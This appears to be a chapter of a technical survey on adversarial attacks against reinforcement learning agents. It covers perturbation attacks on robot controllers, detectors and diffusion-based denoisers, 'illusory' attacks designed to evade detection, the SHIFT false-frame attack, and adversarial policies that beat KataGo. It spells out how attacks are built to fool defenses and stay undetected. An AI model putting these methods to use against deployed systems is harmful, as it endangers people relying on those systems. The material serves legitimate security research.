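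$$\min_{\hat{o}_t,\dots,\hat{o}_{t+k}}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+k}r_i\Big]\quad\text{with each }\hat{o}_i\in B(o_i)$$

This also requires a model of how the robot moves, because later observations depend on earlier actions.

In principle, a learned adversary avoids both problems because it trains on the defended agent's actual returns. But the adversary that Xiong and colleagues describe receives only the current observation, so it can't adjust to the autoencoders' earlier inputs.

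### More reward under the informed attack

Xiong and colleagues report the adaptive results as percentage changes from the oblivious ones. The largest fall in return was 28%, for the opposite attack on Ant with TD3. The return fell in 16 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, stayed the same in one and rose in 23, by as much as 63%. Some of the smaller rises may be noise, but 14 of the 23 were at least 10%.

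The next table converts the percentages back into returns. It shows each agent's return with the defense and no attack, then the lowest return under any of the four attacks. The adaptive figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

| Agent | Defended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, oblivious | Defended, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3506 | 267 | 2219 | 3290 |
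| Hopper, PPO | 3201 | 217 | 2615 | 2200 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4712 | 187 | 4005 | 4760 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3980 | −38 | 1393 | 1170 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8935 | 1017 | 8174 | 7690 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7634 | 274 | 3765 | 4410 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5804 | −893 | 2137 | 1770 |
| Ant, PPO | 5538 | −351 | 1042 | 1460 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5438 | 420 | 4042 | 4820 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4429 | 396 | 1695 | 1800 |

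The rise of 63% occurred on Hopper with TD3. The agent's return was 2219 under the oblivious opposite attack and about 3617 under the adaptive version. The same agent earned 3506 with the defense and no attack, so the adaptive attack apparently did no damage. By the fallback rule, the worst-case return is at most 2219. Someone who looked only at the adaptive results would take the lowest, about 3290, as the worst case, which is nearly half again as high as that bound.

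The right figure for each agent is the lower value in the last two columns, and for six of the ten agents it comes from the oblivious attacks. On Ant with PPO, the oblivious Q-function attack cut the defended agent's return by more than 80%, far more than the 28% fall that Xiong and colleagues describe as the worst case. Their percentage measures how much an attack gained from knowing about the defense, and is a poor measure of how well the agent performs under attack.

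The Walker2d results with TD3 are the clearest sign of a fault in the attacks. The agent earned a return between about 4760 and 4770 under all four adaptive attacks, slightly more than the 4712 it earned without an attack. The defense is unlikely to have neutralized four such different methods equally well when the oblivious opposite attack still reduced the return to 4005. The timing rule may have contributed to the fault, if the attacker waited for low-value states that the defended robot seldom entered.

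### Is it hard to fool both parts?

Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the difficulty of the attacker's task, which is to handle the randomness while fooling both the policy and the detector. That difficulty could explain why adaptive attacks gained little, but not why the best available attack would become weaker. Their explanation tells us why the optimization failed, and it remains open whether a better search would reduce the returns much further.

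The history of a similar defense for image classifiers suggests that it might. *MagNet* (2017) also combined detectors with an autoencoder that repairs the input, and left the classifier unchanged. Its autoencoder repairs images whose perturbations are too small to detect, while the robots' denoiser works on observations that the detector has flagged. Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) showed that an attacker could defeat both parts with only slightly larger changes to the image.

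Some evidence also comes from agents. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate false game frames using one gradient that lowers the value of the agent's action and another that lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A defended Freeway player earned a return of 29.0 under PGD with a budget of 15/255, and the reconstruction error was 4.36. Under one version of the new attack, the return was 10.6 and the error was 1.05. The two goals did compete, since pushing harder to lower the action's value raised the error, but the attack did far better than PGD on both.

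That result shows that an attacker can fool a policy and an autoencoder together in one setting, but it doesn't show that the same is possible on a robot such as Hopper within a budget of 0.075. The attack has no per-pixel budget and can remove a whole object from the picture, and the autoencoder it fools examines each frame without any memory of earlier frames.

The simplest further test is to start each adaptive search from the oblivious perturbation and keep whichever perturbation, original or adapted, leads to the lower return over many episodes. This would remove the reversals, apart from noise, and show whether knowing the defense makes the attack stronger.

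The detector's alarm rate under the adaptive attacks would be just as informative, but Xiong and colleagues report its error rates only for the oblivious attacks. If the alarm still went off at nearly every attacked step, the search rarely evaded the detector. If the alarm stayed silent and the return remained high, the perturbations that passed were harmless, which would support the claim that the two goals conflict.

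The two cases of the attack also need separate tests. In one, the tester would keep the denoiser always on and attack it together with the policy, averaging over the random draws. Luu and colleagues did something similar with simpler autoencoders and brought the returns of several robots most of the way back to their undefended levels. In the other, the tester would attack the bare policy, using only observations that pass the detector. A third test would reveal the random draws to the attacker. If the return then fell sharply, the original attacks probably failed because of the randomness, and the tester should increase the number of draws in EOT until the result stops changing. The learned adversary should also receive the autoencoders' memory as input.

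The published test is inconclusive without such runs. The defense raised every agent's lowest measured return, but for some agents by much less than the adaptive results suggest.

### When the defense does more harm than the attack

The detector wrongly flagged up to 5% of clean observations, but these false alarms did little harm to most agents' performance because the denoiser's estimates were close to the true observations. Other ways of replacing an observation can hurt performance far more.

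RoAd-RL, the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues that also tested Gaussian noise, includes a detector that compares each observation with statistics from recent ones. When the detector flags an observation, the policy receives the last one that seemed clean instead. Another defense clips any value in the observation that is too far from its recent median. The table shows the benchmark's average return over several attack budgets, scaled so that 1 is the return without an attack or defense. SAC is a training algorithm for continuous actions.

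| Agent and attack | No defense | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, deep Q-network, one-step attack | 0.793 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, deep Q-network, PGD | 0.848 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway driving, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The detector's result for the deep Q-network is almost the same under both attacks, so the detector must be causing most of the loss. A lander's height and speed change throughout the descent, so the detector may be mistaking normal changes for attacks, which would leave the policy steering by old readings. The damage depends on the agent, however. With a deep Q-network on the highway task, both defenses left the return within about 2% of the clean level.

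As in the test of Gaussian noise, none of the attacks is adaptive. This hardly matters for the harmful defenses, since an adaptive attack could only lower their returns further. It matters more for the benchmark's most successful defense on LunarLander, which averages the last three observations and raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An attacker who knew about the averaging could push three successive observations in the same direction, but RoAd-RL does not test this.

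## Attacks that imitate normal experience

A detector that looks for odd observations gives attackers a reason to produce ordinary ones. Suppose the braking car compares each radar reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if the distance jumps. An attacker can simulate a drive in which the truck is 15 meters farther away and feed the car those readings from the first one. The reported distance then shrinks just as the car's speed predicts, so no alarm goes off, and the car hits the truck while the readings still show 15 meters to go.

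These false readings are far outside a budget of half a meter, so attacks of this kind need a different limit. Researchers have proposed limiting how much the victim's experience may differ from normal.

### Matching the statistics of whole episodes

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies the limit to everything the victim observes and does in an episode. Most environments are partly random, so the victim's sequence of observations and actions varies between episodes. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of these sequences without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ their distribution under attack $\nu$. A perfect illusory attack falsifies some observations but leaves $\rho_\nu=\rho$. A detector that uses only observations and actions is then useless, because it flags attacked episodes exactly as often as clean ones.

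The smallest example from Franzmeyer and colleagues has a single decision. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks one of two actions, one of which is right in A and the other in B. The reported returns are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the victim earns $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1$ on average.

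An attacker who doesn't care about detection always displays the wrong state, and the victim earns 0. But the victim now sees A in two thirds of all episodes instead of one third, and anyone who keeps count will notice. The perfect illusory attack displays B whenever the state is A, and displays A in half of the episodes that start in B. The victim then sees A with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, as usual. It acts correctly only in the other half of the B episodes, and earns

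$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

A perfect attack is possonly if the environment has some randomness. If every episode starts the same way and each action has a fixed result, the victim can predict every observation, and any false one will contradict the prediction. Randomness in the starting state alone can be enough. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the starting states are symmetric around the upright position. The attacker mirrors the first observation, so that a pole leaning slightly to the left appears to lean to the right. It then ignores the real pole and uses a copy of the simulator to compute each new observation from the last one shown and the victim's action. The victim's corrections keep the simulated pole balanced but push the real one over.

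This attacker has an accurate simulator and no limit on how much it can change the victim's observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't see its true reward while it acts. They argue that rewards are often sparse or delayed, and that an agent may have to infer them from observations the attacker controls. A victim that saw its true reward might notice that its apparent successes brought no reward.

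### A limit on detectability

The relaxed version of the attack tolerates a small difference between the two distributions:

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_\nu[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)=\sum_\tau\rho(\tau)\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\;\le\;\kappa$$

Here $\tau$ is one possible sequence of observations and actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the limit ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. It restricts every possible detector. If a detector flags a share $\alpha$ of clean episodes and a share $p$ of attacked ones, then

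$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)$$

With a false positive rate of 3% and a divergence of 0.05, no detector can flag more than about 12% of attacked episodes.

The bound applies to a single episode, but a victim that observes many episodes can eventually detect any illusory attack that isn't perfect. In the two-state example, suppose the attacker displays A in three quarters of the B episodes instead of half. The victim's return falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the divergence is only 0.057. But over 100 episodes the victim sees A about 50 times instead of 33, and a simple count would usually expose the attack.

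To train an attacker under this limit, Franzmeyer and colleagues subtract the divergence, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the attacker's reward. They increase $\lambda$ while the divergence is above the limit and decrease it while the divergence is below. The divergence between distributions of whole episodes is hard to estimate, so in the larger experiments they instead penalize the squared distance between each displayed observation and the one the simulator predicts from the previous display and the victim's action. This penalty makes each step plausible but doesn't guarantee that the divergence stays below the limit.

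### A learned detector and ten human viewers

In the experiments, the victim used a detector that Tom Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns how the environment normally develops and scores how surprising each new observation is. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a rule that raises an alarm when the surprise accumulates, and set it to flag 3% of clean episodes. The table gives the victim's return, with the share of episodes flagged in parentheses. Both SA-RL (the learned adversary that chooses perturbations directly) and the relaxed illusory attack had a Euclidean budget of 0.2 on normalized observations.

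| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Relaxed illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Staying hidden barely reduced the attack's effectiveness on CartPole. On HalfCheetah, the relaxed attack did less damage than SA-RL but still eliminated the victim's entire return. The perfect attack was much weaker on Hopper, where the victim kept 71% of its return.

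The 0% detection rate for HalfCheetah shows that the relaxed attack was not truly undetectable. The detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1% of the clean ones, about 31 of the 1,000 that Franzmeyer and colleagues ran. The attacked episodes must have been less surprising than normal ones, and a rule that also flags unusually low scores might have caught them. Franzmeyer and colleagues had also tuned the attack's limit to the sensitivity of this one detector. A fair follow-up test would let the defender train a new detector on attacked episodes.

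They also showed ten university students short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and asked whether the system in each clip was the same as in an introductory video. The students answered "no" for 34% of the unattacked clips, 32% of the clips with an illusory attack and 81% of the clips with SA-RL. With so few viewers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the unattacked clips and those with an illusory attack. The task was also hard even without an attack, since the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames and the students wrongly rejected a third of the normal clips. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that people notice SA-RL at this budget than that they can't notice illusory attacks.

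### Reconstructing the true state with diffusion models

Defenders can also use knowledge of normal experience to repair an observation. Two defenses from 2024 do this with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Training adds increasing amounts of Gaussian noise $\xi$ to a clean example $x_0$:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\xi$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks as the noise level $k$ increases. A network learns to estimate the noise $\xi$ from $x_k$ and can then remove noise from a new input in small steps, which moves the input towards the kind of data the network was trained on. If an attacker's perturbation resembles noise, this process removes it too.

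*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) is a defense for robots whose policies learn from recorded data. A diffusion model estimates the true state from the current observation, the last action and its own earlier estimates. An error in one estimate can cause errors in the next, so Yang and Xu train the model over several consecutive steps, using its own estimates as input. In use, they average 50 denoising runs. On Hopper, an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible lowered one policy's normalized score from 96.9 to 32.1. With DMBP, the policy scored 88.9 under the same attack.

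That attack took the denoiser into account, but it was weak. Yang and Xu drew 20 random perturbations, denoised each one, and kept the one that changed the action most. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, so a random draw has a one in 2,048 chance of pushing all of them in the most harmful direction. They used no gradients through the denoiser and no learned adversary, so the original test of DMBP is inconclusive.

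DP-DQN, which Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built for Atari games, produces several candidates instead of one estimate. It adds a little noise to the frame, runs the diffusion model several times, and collects the results in a set $M$ of plausible true frames. The agent then takes the action with the best worst case:

$$a=\arg\max_a\;\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a)$$

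Suppose the car's candidates are distances of 19 and 21 meters. Braking at 30% has a value of 8 at 21 meters but −50 at 19, while braking at 40% has a value of 6 at 21 meters and 5 at 19. The rule picks 40%.

DP-DQN did well at a budget of 15/255, which is large for Atari. Under PA-AD, the learned attack that chooses which action to induce, it scored 19.3 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, while WocaR scored −21 and 21.6. WocaR's Freeway score makes the defense look better than it is, because Sun and Zheng found that the agent had learned to move forward whatever it saw, which earns about 21. Most of DP-DQN's strength seems to come from the diffusion model. In Pong, the diffusion model with an ordinary deep Q-network scored 18.8 under the same attack, while the worst-case rule without the diffusion model scored −21.

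Sun and Zheng attribute the result to the nature of the attacks. Adding bounded noise to every pixel almost never produces a frame that the game could display, so a model of valid frames can recognize the noise and remove it. They acknowledge that an attacker who changed both the pixels and the meaning of a frame would require a stronger defense.

### How SHIFT builds a false frame

A year later, the same two researchers and two colleagues built such an attack, the one that fooled an autoencoder in the previous section. Sun and colleagues call it SHIFT. (Xiaolin Sun leads this group. Yanchao Sun led the work on PA-AD.)

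The first part of SHIFT is a diffusion model that generates the next frame of a game from the last four frames and actions. During training, Sun and colleagues hide this history from the model 10% of the time, so it learns to estimate noise both with and without it. When it generates a frame, it combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\xi=\Gamma\,\xi_\theta(x,\text{history})+(1-\Gamma)\,\xi_\theta(x)$$

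A larger weight $\Gamma$ makes the frame follow the history more closely. The attacker trains one such model per game and can use it against any policy for that game.

Left alone, this model would produce something close to the true next frame, which does no harm. The second part therefore steers each denoising step with the victim's own value function. If $s$ is the true frame and $\hat s$ the current draft of the false one, the attacker moves the draft by

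$$-\Gamma_2\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The victim chooses its action from the false frame, but the value function evaluates that action in the true frame. The draft therefore moves towards frames that lead the victim to take bad actions, and $\Gamma_2$ controls how strongly the attacker steers it that way.

Pushing too hard makes the frame look wrong. The third part is an autoencoder that the attacker trained on clean frames. After each denoising step, the attacker also moves the draft in the direction that lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

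SHIFT has two versions, which give the diffusion model different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so the false frame resembles the real scene except for a few important details. In a driving simulator, for example, it erases the pedestrians on a crosswalk but leaves the road and buildings in place. SHIFT-I uses the history that the victim has seen, including earlier false frames, and leaves out the last action to give the model more freedom. Each false frame then continues the previous ones, so the victim sees an episode that gradually departs from the real one. In the driving example, the false frames show the car already past the crosswalk.

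The attacker can also limit the attack to the steps where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. On the other steps, SHIFT-O shows the true frame. SHIFT-I can't do this because the true frame wouldn't fit the false frames before it, so it keeps generating frames but stops steering them with the value function. A SHIFT-I attack on "a quarter of steps" therefore still shows the victim false frames on the other three quarters.

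### Results on Freeway and Pong

Without a defense or an attack, the agent scored 34.1 on Freeway and 21.0 on Pong. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under both PGD and PA-AD with a perturbation budget of 15/255. SHIFT-O lowered the score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. The next table adds other defenses, as well as attacks on only a quarter of the steps.

| Game and defense | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, quarter of steps | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, quarter of steps |
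|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, none | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Freeway, WocaR | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Freeway, DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Freeway, DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Pong, none | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |

In Pong, SHIFT-I reduced both diffusion defenses, DP-DQN and DMBP, to about the undefended level. In Freeway, it did the same to DP-DQN, but DMBP kept part of its benefit. SHIFT-O did less damage in Freeway. Under that attack, DP-DQN scored 21.8, about what an agent earns by moving forward regardless of what it observes, while the undefended agent fell to 1.2.

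SHIFT-O had much less effect on Freeway when it attacked only a quarter of the steps. DMBP still scored 31.0, and DP-DQN scored 28.0, which is close to its score without an attack. The attack did more damage on Pong, where attacking just 15% of steps lowered DMBP's score from 21.0 to −0.6, probably because the agent loses a point for a single missed ball.

On Freeway, SHIFT-I did more damage when it steered fewer frames. When the attacker used the value function at only a quarter of the steps, DP-DQN's score fell from 10.6 to 7.4 and DMBP's from 19.2 to 14.6. Much of the harm may therefore come from replacing the screen rather than from the choice of false frames. Running SHIFT-I without any steering would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a run.

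As in earlier experiments, the share of actions an attack changed did not correspond to how much it lowered the score. SHIFT-O changed 22.8% of DP-DQN's actions in Freeway, fewer than the 26.9% changed by rotating every frame one degree, but DP-DQN scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 27.2 under rotation.

### "All known defenses"

Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT can "break all known defenses", but they tested it against only five: SA regularization, WocaR, a related training method called CAR-DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP. Their survey of earlier work describes several others that they did not test, including PROTECTED, the detect-and-denoise defense by Xiong and colleagues, the curvature-based detector SO-INRD, and GRAD, which trains robots against attacks whose perturbations are linked across time steps. They explain that PROTECTED and GRAD need more than 20 hours of training even for simple robots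 and would take too much computation to train on images. That reason does not apply to SO-INRD, whose inventors tested it on Pong and other Atari games.

DMBP was also a slightly unusual target because Yang and Xu designed it for lists of sensor values, not images. SHIFT also didn't break every defense that Sun and colleagues did test. On Freeway, no version of SHIFT brought WocaR's score below 20.2 or SA regularization's below 19.4. In Sun and Zheng's tests on the same game, ordinary PGD at 15/255 had reduced SA regularization's score to 0. SHIFT reaches frames that PGD can't produce but misses harmful frames that PGD finds, so it isn't simply a stronger attack.

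The detection tests have similar gaps. Two detectors that measure the change between consecutive frames flagged PGD at 15/255 but not SHIFT. A car that vanishes from Freeway changes few pixels, so a small change between frames is weak evidence that the game could have produced it. Lin and colleagues' frame predictor, which compares each frame with a forecast, would be a more suitable test of SHIFT-O.

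Another detector, DIRE, looks for traces that diffusion models leave in images. It flagged over 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues trained DIRE on frames made without SHIFT's steering, and they suspect that the steering removes the traces. A defender could add SHIFT's frames to the training data. SHIFT's low reconstruction errors are also weak evidence of stealth, because the attack lowers the error of the same autoencoder used to measure it.

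SHIFT is also limited by its speed. It needs about 0.2 seconds per frame on the graphics card that Sun and colleagues used, about twelve times the 16 milliseconds that Tekgul and Marchal measured between Pong frames. Sun and colleagues nevertheless consider it fast enough for real-time attacks.

### Does leaving the budget break a defense?

Most defenses are meant to resist only perturbations within a set budget. Athalye and colleagues attacked each image classifier under its original threat model, so a successful attack disproved the defense's robustness claim. SHIFT has no per-pixel budget, so its changes can exceed the limit a defense was built for. A certificate for a smoothed agent, for example, would remain true even if SHIFT defeated the agent.

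Some attacks outside the budget would defeat any policy. Suppose a frame with a pedestrian and a frame without one are both normal, and the attacker may show the second in place of the first. A policy that acts only on the current frame can't distinguish a hidden pedestrian from an empty crosswalk, so it must either brake at every empty crosswalk or hit some pedestrians. Better training can't fix this because the frame lacks the necessary information. Under a perfect illusory attack, even remembering earlier observations doesn't help.

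However, the budget is only a proxy for what an attacker can do unnoticed. Someone who controls the camera feed can erase a pedestrian as easily as add a faint haze, but a per-pixel limit allows haze over the whole picture and forbids erasing an object that covers a few pixels. By other measures, SHIFT-O's changes were tiny. On a standard index of image similarity, where 1 means identical, its Freeway frames scored 0.9990, compared with 0.9972 for PGD at the smallest budget of 1/255.

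Sun and Zheng also presented DP-DQN as independent of the attacker's budget, except against attacks that change a frame's meaning. SHIFT shows that this exception matters. It does not show that DP-DQN fails against the bounded noise that Sun and Zheng tested.

DP-DQN's resistance to bounded noise is less certain than either paper suggests. Raising PGD's budget on Freeway from 1/255 to 15/255 lowered the score only from 30.0 to 29.0, and the share of changed actions fell from 3.5% to 3.2%. When an attack gains little from a larger budget, that is one warning sign of hidden gradients. Sun and colleagues say the attack has little effect because bounded noise can't change a frame's meaning. That is plausible for Pong, where moving the ball changes some pixels by far more than 15 brightness levels. But a diffusion model is itself a neural network, and an attacker may be able to make it reconstruct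 the wrong frame.

The running times suggest that nobody tried this properly. Sun and colleagues report about 0.02 seconds for ten steps of PGD, but their fast diffusion model takes ten times as long to generate a single frame. Unless they timed PGD on an agent without the defense, the attack was probably oblivious, because its gradients can hardly have passed through DP-DQN's diffusion model in that time.

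For image classifiers, attacks through the diffusion model work. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over thousands of layers, the memory needed to store all those layers, and the randomness of the process. BPDA with the identity function had failed against such defenses. Their attack stores only the intermediate images and recomputes one segment of the chain at a time, which solves the memory problem. To strengthen the gradient, it adds a loss at many points along the chain:

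$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_k\big[w_k\,d(x_k,x'_k)\big]$$

Here $x_k$ is the image at noise level $k$ as noise is added, $x'_k$ is the image at the same level as noise is removed, $d$ is a distance and $w_k$ is a weight. Increasing the distance between the two images makes the model reconstruct the wrong image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack lowered the accuracy of defended classifiers by over 20% compared with the best earlier attacks.

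Applying the same method to DP-DQN at 15/255 would test the defense's robustness within the budget. If the score stayed near 29, that would support the explanation based on changes of meaning. If it collapsed, an attacker could defeat the defense without SHIFT. DP-DQN's weakness to changes of meaning is well supported, but the evidence on its robustness within the budget will remain inconclusive until someone runs this test.

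### Three properties that are hard to combine

Sun and colleagues argue that current attacks on image-based agents face a trilemma, in which each attack achieves at most two of three properties. They define these properties using valid frames, which are the frames the game can produce. A false frame changes the meaning if the nearest valid frame is not the true one. It is consistent with history if that nearest valid frame could follow the last few frames the victim saw. A run of false frames is close to the truth if its total distance from the true frames stays below a threshold.

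| Attack | Changes the meaning | Consistent with history | Close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or PA-AD with a small budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

SHIFT-O has trouble with history because objects disappear suddenly. SHIFT-I avoids these sudden changes, but its imaginary episode moves further and further from the real one.

The trilemma describes existing attacks, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better one could combine all three properties. Some attacks on simpler sensors already seem to combine them. A radar reading of 20.5 meters is as valid as one of 20, so even a small perturbation changes the meaning. The gradual drift described in the previous section is also consistent with history and close to the truth. Mirroring the starting position of a nearly upright pole has all three properties at first too,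 and stops being close to the truth only as the real pole falls. In CartPole the fall took about 30 steps, so a defender has little time to notice the difference.

An illusion that is far from the truth can fail as soon as the victim gets one reading that the attacker doesn't control. If the display shows that the car has passed the crosswalk but a protected wheel counter puts it ten meters short, no amount of consistency among the false frames can explain the difference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single true state is enough to expose SHIFT-I, provided it arrives before the harm is done. Suppose an attack needs 30 steps and a trusted reading arrives at random in 5% of steps. The chance that none arrives in time is

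$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$$

A trusted reading can expose an attack only if it measures something the attacker has changed. A wheel counter would not expose SHIFT-O, because the display shows the car in its true position and omits only the pedestrian. A second camera or a radar might detect the pedestrian. For a game-playing agent, the true reward could serve as the trusted reading, since an imaginary crossing in Freeway earns no point.

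An agent that detects the attack also needs a safe way to act without its observations. On Freeway, moving forward without looking at the screen scores about 21, twice what DP-DQN scored by acting on the frames that SHIFT-I showed it at every step.

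## Superhuman Go programs against freshly trained opponents

An opponent in a game can mislead the victim through its own moves, without falsifying any observation. In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents for simulated humanoid robots. In one of their games, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, practicing against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. They froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The new blocker won 87% of the games, compared with just under half for an ordinary blocker.

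Like the Freeway player under SHIFT-I, the runner did better against the attack when it had less information. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of its games against the same adversary but lost more often to an ordinary blocker.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against ordinary blockers. Training against both kinds of blocker preserved most of that skill. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new blockers against them in the same way. The new blockers won at least as often as the first adversary had, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues thought that repeated retraining might still protect against a range of adversaries, and later experiments tested this on Go programs that play far better than any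 human.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and a time advantage in his official 2026 match against KataGo (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

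KataGo's neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before it moves, the program also searches through possible continuations. Each visit follows one line of play from the current position to a new one, which the network then evaluates. In AlphaZero, the program whose method KataGo adapts, each step along the line is the move $a$ that maximizes

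$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result found so far after move $a$ in position $s$, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of earlier visits to the position or the move. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. With a single visit, the program chooses its move directly from the network's output. More visits can correct the network's mistakes, but the correction is slow if the network assigns the right move a low probability or evaluates the positions after it incorrectly.

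Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it seems to evaluate the ring as safe until the adversary is one move from capturing it. KataGo usually loses the game after losing the ring.

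The adversary loses even to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because it shows that the adversary has found a specific flaw in KataGo and hasn't just become a better Go player. Human experts have learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Training against a frozen victim

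Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. KataGo's ordinary training uses the moves of both sides because the same network plays both.

The adversary also has to predict its opponent's moves. On its own turns in the search tree, it chooses moves in roughly the usual way. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move from the resulting probabilities. This requires gray-box access, which means the attacker can evaluate the network on any position but can't read its weights or compute gradients through it. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access.

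The prediction is imperfect because the real KataGo searches before it moves. The attacker can instead run KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Against KataGo at eight visits, one early adversary won 15% of its games using the prediction without search and 88% using the full search.

A new adversary starts from random weights and would lose almost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first plays early versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then versions that search more. It moves to the next opponent when its win rate passes a threshold.

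The first weakness this training found was that KataGo could be tricked into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 99.9% of the time after 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. (A GPU-day here is one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor from 2017.) Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained an adversary against the patched program. This second run produced the cyclic attack, which was therefore an adaptive attack.

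### Practicing known attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions that resemble the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo thus practiced both sides of these positions without playing the adversary. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack, but after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

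In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. The original adversary no longer won any games, but further training raised its win rate to 92%. That training took 8% of the compute used for the defense, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

The developer responded in February 2024 by adding positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the win rate of one, a cyclic adversary, had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the win rate of the other, which used a different method, had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days against the newest network, and the resulting attack, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

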